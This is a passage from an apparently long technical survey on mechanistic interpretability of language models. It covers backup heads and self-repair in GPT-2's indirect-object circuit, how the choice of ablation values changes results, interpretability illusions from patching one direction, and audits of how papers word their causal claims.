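| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 9.7 | Tracks subjects of clauses | 0.336 | 0.364 |
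| 11.2 | Mostly copies the first "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are knocked out. The name movers are therefore not the main source of the redundancy that these heads' negative INT had suggested. Heads 10.2 and 11.2, which behave less like name movers, respond most to the knockout, and 11.2 switches from harming the answer to supporting it.

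This does not refute Wang and colleagues' original observation. They selected backups by their direct effects after the knockout, not by how much those effects had grown, so a head that already wrote the answer before the knockout could qualify. They also measured only direct effects, whereas the NIE includes the responses of later components. Head 10.10, for instance, might write more of the answer after the knockout without becoming more necessary. But the label "backup name mover" suggests a change of role that three of the four most typical members do not show when measured by NIE.

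With the name movers intact, the negative name mover 10.7 has an NIE of −1.25, so ablating it helps the network. After the knockout, its NIE is +0.27. This change of 1.52 is larger than the changes of all eight backups combined (about 1.06), although one can't treat such figures as shares of the total recovery.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains why head 10.7 stops opposing the answer. An experiment in the paper replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using an activation from a prompt with three unrelated names. The negative heads, which normally attend more to "Mary", then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John". They reduce the logit of "Mary" largely because the name movers have already written that name, so removing the name movers also removes much of the opposition.

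### A role in the intact network or a response to damage

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two small models. In both, a component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f. In one, f = −x, so f erases whatever x writes. In the other, f is 0 while x works normally, and becomes u if an experimenter changes x. Setting x to 0 has these effects:

| | f before | f after | y before | y after |
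|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | u | u | u |

Ablating x leaves the output unchanged and raises f by u in both models, so a knockout can't distinguish them, even if the experimenter records exactly how much f changes. Distinguishing them requires measuring f in the intact network, where it already counteracts x in the erasure model but contributes nothing in the backup model. The backup model is a case of preemption because f contributes only after x is ablated.

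Head 10.7 fits the erasure model, since it opposes the answer before any intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair in general is the release of opposition already present in the clean run, and tests this idea in four instruction-tuned models and on the IOI circuit. This explanation also fits head 11.2, which favours the wrong name until the name movers are knocked out. It fits head 10.2 less clearly, because that head already slightly supports the answer before the knockout.

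Both kinds of response can occur together. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. Suppression of the copied answer fell almost to zero, while backup heads contributed more. The paper then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The suppressing heads opposed the answer less, as expected if they read the retrieval heads' output directly. The backup heads did not contribute more, so losing that direct input cannot by itself explain why they respond when the retrieval heads are removed.

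Components also commonly oppose each other in newer models, even when nothing has been knocked out. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in the first two thirds of the network tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the removed direction instead, particularly early in the network. They caution that such extreme changes create states the model never encounters in normal use, and that the response to removal may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. The correcting pattern emerged during pretraining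 but was absent from GPT-2, so it can't be what happens in the IOI circuit.

A component that is inactive on one prompt may still have a regular function on other text. Rushing and Nanda observed some of the backup name movers moving names on more general text. When they replaced the backups' input with the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the earlier heads usually remove it once they have done the task. Rushing and Nanda speculate that a network contains many heads that could do a job, and that the first suitable one does it. They also note, as evidence against this hypothesis, that previous token and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

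If that account is right, the backups do not exist to cover for failed heads, and they do not regularly contribute to the IOI answer. The knockout is evidence that they can supply the name, but a researcher would need to find their contribution in the clean run to claim that they did so on a given prompt.

A further intervention can show how much one component contributes to the repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines the repair that head u provides after the ablation of a set S as

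m(ablate S) − m(ablate S, freeze u),

where m is the measure of performance. The first term lets u respond, while the second prevents it from doing so. In 11 of 12 test cases, covering name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads, this quantity correlated positively with how much a candidate head's effect grew after the first ablation. That makes growth a useful sign of repair, but a freezing test still credits heads that merely stop opposing the answer, so the intact activation remains necessary for interpreting the result.

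### How far the IOI results extend

The most detailed evidence comes from one task in a model with 144 attention heads. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these heads did not attend to either name. The same groups may therefore not exist even in that model.

The reanalysis also relied on groups that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Because Vaidyanathan and colleagues knew which heads were name movers, they could ablate those three together and see which other heads changed. In an unfamiliar network, the same three heads would be one of 487,344 possible triples. Vaidyanathan and colleagues concede that interactions become hard to interpret when a function is spread across many components instead of belonging to distinct groups, and that such groups may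 not exist in other models or tasks.

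## How the replacement values affect the result

Every ablation replaces a component's output with some other value, because later layers need some input in its place. Two experimenters who ablate the same components can therefore get different results if they insert different values. This partly explains why ablating the heads outside the IOI circuit reduced performance by 0.46 in one study and by 1.44 in another.

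### What each value removes and adds

| Value inserted | What it removes | What it may add | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | A state that later layers never meet | What if the component wrote nothing? |
| Mean over the task's inputs | Whatever varies between those inputs | An average that matches no input | What if it always wrote its average output? |
| Value from a random input of the task | Information about the current input | Information about another input | What if it responded to another input? |
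| Value from the paired corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | The corrupted prompt's own content | What if only the information under study changed? |
| Optimised constant | Information about the current input | As little misleading information as possible | How well could the network do without this component's information? |

Suppose a head adds the same vector on every IOI prompt, such as one that makes all names more likely. Replacing the head's output with zero removes that vector, while replacing it with its average over IOI prompts keeps it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warn in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zeros and random noise can both push a network well outside its usual range of activations, and that averages and values from other inputs keep it closer. Depending on the study, "resampling" can mean using values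 from random task inputs or from corrupted prompts.

A small example shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. A component's value A is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and the network outputs A², so its normal outputs are 1 and 9. The loss is the average squared difference from the normal output.

| Replacement for A | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
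| Mean (2) | 4 | 17 |
| Value from a random input | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Best constant (√5 ≈ 2.24) | 5 | 16 |

All four replacements remove the information about which kind of input the network has received. The losses differ because the network responds differently to each value.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a measure of a component's importance should reflect the best performance the network could have achieved without it. Replacing a value can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts information that misleads them, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a conflict with what the intact components carry. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's value with the constant

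a\* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where X is a random input from the task, M(X) is the network's normal output, M_A(X, a) is its output with component A set to a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No formula gives a\*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Their main theoretical result is that no input-independent replacement can have a lower expected loss. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw from several constants. The expected loss of a random draw is an average of the constants' losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the example above, the unavoidable loss is 16, and spoofing adds 25 under zero ablation, 1 under mean ablation and 16 under resampling.

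Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. One column below shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from paired corrupted prompts. The other gives the optimal loss as a percentage of each method's loss, for the median component.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with paired values | Optimal loss relative to this loss |
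|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Paired corrupted prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, replacing zero with a better constant eliminates almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. A researcher who used zeros would attribute the whole loss to removing the component's information.

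However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network ever produces the best constant. In the example, A is never 2.24. Minimising spoofing also isn't always desirable, because for the NIE the misleading content is part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

In a circuit test, Li and Janson fit one constant for every component with ablated connections. Enough adjustable constants could make a poor circuit look good, so *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares random circuits with circuits found by search. On IOI, random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 even with optimal constants, against 0.176 for a circuit found by search. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. The constants therefore can't make just any circuit look good. They might still make the circuits found by search look better than they are, since the search adjusts connections and constants together.

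With circuits of 1,000 edges on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with paired corrupted values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with values from random inputs. Li and Janson also compared the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand with the best ones their search found. Under optimal ablation, a circuit of the same size as the manual IOI circuit had a loss only 29% lower, while under the other methods smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the manual circuit's. They take this as a sign that the other methods exaggerate the manual circuit's faults. This assumes that the manual circuit contains the right components, which the incompleteness tests on IOI give some reason to doubt.

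The corruption method can also change where a behaviour seems to take place. Li and Janson repeated the factual recall experiments on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. They then restored the clean outputs at the last token in windows of five neighbouring attention layers. With noise, the best window recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. This sharper localisation would be more useful if correct, but there is no independent record of where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts to check it against. *MIB* (2025), which describes the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has since included optimised constants among its options for circuit discovery.

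### Faithfulness scores under different tests

Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test of the IOI circuit under several conditions. The original score was 87% of the network's logit difference.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Substantially higher |
| Use values from single corrupted prompts instead of means | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
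| Ignore the token positions specified for each head | Lower |
| Compute the means over more corrupted prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole network does, so it is not a better result. Ablating edges at the specified token positions gave a median well over 100%, even though this version of the test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used single corrupted prompts and ignored token positions. Both changes lower the score, so they help explain the loss of 1.44.

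Ablating edges removes connections that ablating heads leaves in place, such as those between two circuit heads that are not linked in the hypothesis. The score was higher even though more of the network was removed, which suggests that some of those connections pushed the output away from the right answer.

The score depends on how it is averaged across prompts, because a few prompts can dominate the average. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average difference (2) by the network's (2.05) gives a score of 98%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On IOI, Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent and a wide spread even among typical prompts. A circuit can therefore score well on average despite large errors in both directions on individual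 prompts.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive to the choice of replacement values. One completes descriptions of function arguments in Python code, in a model with four attention layers. Its score under edge ablation was much higher with means than with values from corrupted prompts. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B. Using means everywhere removes the athlete's sport, so the model is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Using values from a corrupted prompt about an athlete in a different sport also inserts a wrong answer, so the model is right 0% of the time.

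A compiled model illustrates why there may be no single correct circuit. The model computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. The edge doesn't count as part of the circuit if its value is replaced with one from another input of the same length, because nothing changes, but it does count if the value is replaced with zero, because the program loses the position and breaks. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with values from corrupted inputs, and their search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used corrupted inputs for both, and made all the methods work on edges, three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

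Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. On IOI, replacing activations with zeros tests for everything the network needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Replacing them with their means over IOI prompts tests only how the network chooses the right name, given that it will output one.

Later work supports parts of this. Li and Janson's random IOI circuits had average losses between 2.7 and 6.5 depending on the ablation value, so this sensitivity is not limited to circuits found by hand. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia 70M whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's, so extreme scores do recur, though that study did not compare ablation values. All these models are small by 2026 standards, but the compiled example does not depend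 on size, since it follows from what the two replacements remove.

### Joint states that no input produces

When an experimenter stacks patches, each inserted value can be normal for its component even if no input produces the combination. Suppose two components write one number each, a and b, and a² + b² = 1 on every input, so the pair always lies on the unit circle. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking a from the first and b from the second gives (1, 1), which no input produces because it is √2 from the centre instead of 1. Inserting the mean of each value can also create an impossible pair. If the inputs are spread evenly around the circle, both means are 0, and (0, 0) isn't on the circle.

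The effect on the output depends on how later components respond. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a + b − 1.5). On the circle, a + b never exceeds √2 ≈ 1.41, so the unit outputs 0 on every input. The clean input in this experiment gives (a, b) = (0, −1).

| State | a | b | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a patched from (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b patched from (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
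| Both patches | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neither patch alone activates the unit, but the two together do. The experimenter would measure a cross-interaction of size 0.5 and might infer that the components back each other up or work together. The interaction occurs in the patched network but plays no part in how the network handles any actual input.

The possible distance grows with the number of patches. If the squares of k activations always add up to 1, any one of them can still equal 1 on some input, so taking each from a different input can produce a state √k from the centre, which is 5 for 25 patches. Causal scrubbing is particularly prone to this because it can mix dozens of inputs in one run. Taking all the values from a single run keeps the patched components consistent with one another, since a and b then come from the same point on the circle, but they may still conflict with the unpatched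 components.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that repeatedly swapping single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural state, unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In such a box, the range of each activation doesn't depend on the others. Components that respond to the same input will rarely be independent in this way.

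### An illusion from patching one direction

A mismatch can also arise within a single component. Researchers often patch one direction in a component's activation instead of the whole vector, because networks seem to represent many features as directions. If h is the activation in the current run, h′ the activation in another, and v a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

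The patch replaces the amount of v in h and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

h₁ is disconnected, meaning that no change to it affects the output. h₂ is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output. The table shows the results of patching values from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1.

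| Patch | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch in the last row succeeds as completely as the patch to h₃, without touching h₃. The two inputs differ along the chosen direction because they differ in h₁. The patch splits that difference equally between h₁ and h₂, adding 2 to h₂ and therefore 4 to the output. No input activates h₂, so the patch changes the output through a path that the unpatched network doesn't use. Patching both h₁ and h₂ in full has no effect, so a narrower patch isn't necessarily safer.

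Makelov and colleagues studied the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small to find a case in a language model. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers respond to that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that has the desired effect on the output when patched. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

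In the results below, a decrease of 100% means that the right name no longer has an advantage on average. The last column gives the proportion of patches after which the model chose the wrong name, which was the intended effect.

| Patch | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of the direction that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
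| The part that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the correct name's advantage, but replacing it along only one direction removed nearly half of that advantage. Neither part of that direction had this effect alone. The patch made the MLP's output differ strongly between the two name orders along the direction that guides the name movers' attention, where it had barely differed before.

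Many such directions are possible because this MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They don't reject the method entirely, because the direction in the residual stream held up in their further tests.

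### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that represents something real will often include an ignored part. They conclude that removing that part and patching again is a poor test for illusions.

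They apply the test to h₃ in the copying network. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would thus reject the one direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. However, the output is 1.8 only if the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss worse, but here it does not. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, however. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps 20%. In this network, the test therefore fails to separate the two with or without rescaling.

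Wu and colleagues also find the language-model evidence weak. They interpret flipping only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, and they point out that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example is less damaging than it seems, because it starts near a tie, while the average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components carry the signal, so one component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't flip the answer. The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so the direction might only produce one particular answer.

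The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of the network's mechanism. The disconnected activation (x, 0, 0) is the sum of (x/2, x/2, 0), which adds x to the output, and (x/2, −x/2, 0), which subtracts x. Wu and colleagues can therefore describe the network as computing x − x + x, with a second copy of the input that normally cancels out. They would regard such latent structure in a language model as an interesting discovery. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible that MLPs throughout a language model contain pairs of representations that cancel perfectly. They also note that rotating the small network's hidden layer can exchange the roles of the directions, whereas doing this in GPT-2 would require mixing activations from different components.

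The whole-MLP patch can't distinguish between the two readings, because a component with two cancelling signals would also have no overall effect. On either reading, the patch counts against the claim that this MLP helps produce the normal answer. The direction's effect supports only the claim that changing the direction changes the output. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for edits to learned features in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, where a controlled effect is evidence about the edit, but explaining the unmodified computation requires further evidence.

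### Measuring and reducing divergence

To find out how common unnatural states are, Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with patched ones for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of distributed alignment search. They measured the distance between each patched vector and its natural counterpart, and also the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. With all three interventions, the patched set was further from the natural one than two samples of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such studies wrong.

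They call a divergence harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null space, meaning that adding it to any natural activation leaves the output unchanged. Even then, it may affect claims about the network's intermediate steps. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Each class has two inputs, and the experimenter tries to make the network treat B inputs as A inputs by adding the average difference between the classes' activations.

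| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the intended answer, but the first works through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. The sums alone would not show this. A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. When Grant and colleagues add a context signal to the network, it still classifies the patched first B input as A while the signal is weak, but switches to a third class at a strength of 0.75. Without the patch, the network doesn't choose the third class until the signal reaches 1.

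One remedy is to add a penalty when fitting the directions to patch. It penalises the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch is supposed to produce. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the proportion of patches that gave the predicted output. On a synthetic task, a version of the penalty used alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions fitted this way also transferred better to a group of classes they had not been fitted on.

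The method reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues concede that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The method's target can also be unnatural. In the three-unit example, the average of the two A inputs gives a sum of 0, so the network would not assign that average to class A. Grant and colleagues have no general rule for recognising harmful divergence, partly because whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made.

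### When an unnatural state undermines a claim

An unnatural state doesn't undermine a claim about control, such as "adding this vector makes the model refuse", provided that the effect holds in the contexts where someone intends to use the intervention. A claim about normal computation requires the effect to pass through later components in a way that also occurs on natural inputs. The patch to the second B input meets this condition even though the patched activation is unnatural, but the patch to the first B input does not.

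A failed faithfulness test is harder to interpret than a successful one. A circuit may score badly because it lacks important components or because the inserted values disrupted the components it has. If it scores well with means, with values from several other inputs and with optimised constants, the result is unlikely to depend on one peculiar replacement. Errors could still offset each other, and agreement between the methods would not reveal a component whose contribution is constant across the task, since all three can preserve that contribution.

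Some causal questions can't be answered without unnatural states. On the circle, changing a while b stays fixed means leaving the circle, unless the new value is −a. To separate the effects of two variables that always vary together, researchers have to create a combination that never occurs naturally. The result is evidence of how later components would respond to that combination, but researchers need separate evidence to tell whether the components ever respond that way on real inputs.

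Some of that evidence is easy to collect. Researchers can record which later units become active in the patched run and check whether those units are ever active on natural inputs with the same answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists unnatural hidden states among the main risks of patching and recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and control patches to unrelated states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, automates part of the work. It flags a patched activation that lies far from its component's usual distribution, then labels it harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference between the outputs and pernicious otherwise. Effect size is a crude criterion, since a large effect may still follow the normal route. The library also fits a separate distribution to each component, so it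 would not flag the state (1, 1) in the circle example, where each value is ordinary but the combination is not.

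## What published claims assert and what would support them

Researchers usually report patching results with claims such as "these heads perform the task" or "this is the circuit". These claims often go beyond what the experiments measured, and in 2026 two groups audited published papers to find out how often. Both groups took their standards from statistical methods for studying people and economies, and some of those standards don't apply to a network that anyone can rerun.

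### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply them to language models. Take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Association | Can we predict from the activations in layer 5 which city the model will name? |
| Intervention | If we replace those activations, does the city change, on average over many prompts? |
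| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would the model have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had held its values from "The Colosseum is in"? |

Each level requires stronger evidence than the one before. If a classifier can decode the city from layer 5, the information is present there, but later layers may not use it. Patching layer 5 shows whether they do.

Joshi and colleagues argue that most patching studies reach only the second level, where they support claims about an edit's average effect on the output over the tested prompts. Pearl's recipe for the third level is to infer the background factors behind the observed case, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching performs only the second of these steps, because the other two require a structural model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on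 the others and on the background factors. They also place necessity at the third level. A component is necessary on a given input if ablating it would have changed the output, and they say establishing this requires specifying what is held fixed.

### Rerunning the same input

With a patient, the first step is the hard one because nobody can list all the background factors behind a recovery. A network has no hidden background factors. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) represents a network as a causal model whose only background variable is the input, so the input and the patch together determine every activation. The first step therefore only requires keeping the same prompt. The network itself is the structural model that Joshi and colleagues find missing, so the third step is a forward pass.

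A single rerun of the Eiffel Tower prompt is therefore enough to answer the third question in the table, as it is for nested counterfactuals. The experimenter has to specify which later components recompute and, if the model samples its words at random, reuse the same random draws. Joshi and colleagues express necessity as the difference between two outputs on the same input, one of them with the component set to zero, which is exactly what one ablation run measures.

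Their objection does apply to papers that report only averages. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is zero, although the head matters on every prompt. But the experimenter already has the individual results and only needs to report them.

A rerun still leaves several disputes open. Whether a head with a backup counts as necessary depends on whether the backup may recompute, so a claim of necessity is ambiguous unless it specifies this. Joshi and colleagues are right to insist on that specification, even though the network supplies the structural model.

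No single rerun can show that a circuit is unique either, because that requires ruling out every other circuit, and searches of very small networks have found many that fit equally well. This problem has nothing to do with levels, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so evidence from the right level can still fit several explanations.

A claim about what a variable means needs further evidence. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts differ in landmark, city, country and associated language, so a successful patch doesn't show that layer 5 encodes location. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "honesty". If honesty and formality always vary together in the prompts used to label it, "formality" fits just as well, and choosing between the labels requires prompts in which honesty and formality vary separately.

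Finally, a rerun tests only one input. Researchers can rerun other prompts, but a claim about untested prompts assumes that the result also holds for them. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stopped working when experimenters paraphrased the question.

### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues compared wording with evidence for 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They assigned each claim two levels, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts, and recorded a gap if the second was higher. They normally counted activation patching as level 2. They also placed the word "mediates" at level 2, but placed "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" at level 3.

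Of the 185 scorable claims, 41.1% had a gap of one level and 12.4% a gap of two. In total, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Gaps were as common in the main text as in abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain them. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%.

These figures depend heavily on the coder. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the original annotations under human supervision. When seven language models recoded the same claims from a fixed prompt, the proportion with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's own figure fell to 41.9%. The seven models' agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

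The coding rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". They treated "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness, even where the writer may have meant only "the circuit we found". Leaving out the 12 gaps that depended only on rules like these lowers the total to 47%.

More seriously, the score mixes different kinds of overstatement. Joshi and colleagues say that uniqueness is not a matter of levels, yet their rules place "the circuit" on level 3. Their checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, but the audit treats it as counterfactual. The audit therefore supports the modest conclusion that readers could take roughly half of these claims to mean more than the method established. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

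### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, another position paper, ask whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. Their model is econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect explains near the start why the data can reveal it. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

- *Circuit completeness*: the targeted components account for all causal pathways.
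- *Pathway exclusivity*: patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the output measure captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

A high faithfulness score does not test these assumptions. Lin and Liu call it "validation metric substitution" when a paper offers such a score as causal support without stating the assumptions.

They call all three "identification assumptions", which is a loose use of the term. Measuring the effect of a specified patch requires none of them, because the experimenter sets the activation directly. A researcher needs them only when moving from "this patch had this effect" to "these components are the mechanism".

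In Lin and Liu's first audit, one coder examined 10 papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five offered a validation score in place of such assumptions, and another three did so in part. The coder also judged that no paper contained a test that could have refuted its assumptions. That seems harsh on the paper by Wang and colleagues, which is in the sample and includes a completeness test that revealed large failures in their circuit. Lin and Liu also say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, although the circuit has 26.

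For the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Again they found no dedicated section. Lin and Liu regard this as their most robust result, but an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper contains. The 10-paper audit is better evidence because it included searches of the main text, though it covers only those ten papers.

The larger audit's other results are also uncertain. The number of papers that substituted a validation score was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. In 57% of cases, the two coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally be because the coders had only abstracts to judge from.

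### Five disclosures, applied to a knockout

Lin and Liu propose that any paper with a causal claim make five disclosures. They sketch the disclosures for the whole IOI circuit, but a narrower claim shows better what each one adds. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Suppose a paper concludes from this that GPT-2 small can do the IOI task without its name movers.

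| Disclosure | What the paper could write |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is causal or an association | It is causal, and concerns the joint ablation of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. |
| The strategy that supports it | We compare the logit difference on the same prompts with and without the ablation. We insert averages over prompts with three unrelated names and let all later components recompute. |
| The assumptions, with reasons for believing them | The averages remove what the heads convey about the names. The logit difference reflects success at the task. The prompts represent the sentences that the claim covers. |
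| A test of each assumption, or a finding that would count against it | We repeat the ablation with other replacement values, count how often the right name wins, and try new sentence templates. |
| How the conclusion changes if an assumption fails | If the loss is small only with these averages, the heads may still be conveying something that the task needs. If new templates cause a large loss, the claim holds only for the original ones. |

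These assumptions leave out pathway exclusivity because the claim doesn't require it. The knockout's measured effect includes the backup heads' response, which helps explain why the network can do without the name movers.

A paper that used the same 5% to argue that the name movers contribute little in the intact network would be wrong. That argument requires pathway exclusivity, but other components change their output after the ablation. Path patching, which freezes the later components, would measure the name movers' contribution in the intact network. Stating the assumptions helps separate two claims that a reader could easily confuse.

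### Testing circuits against chance

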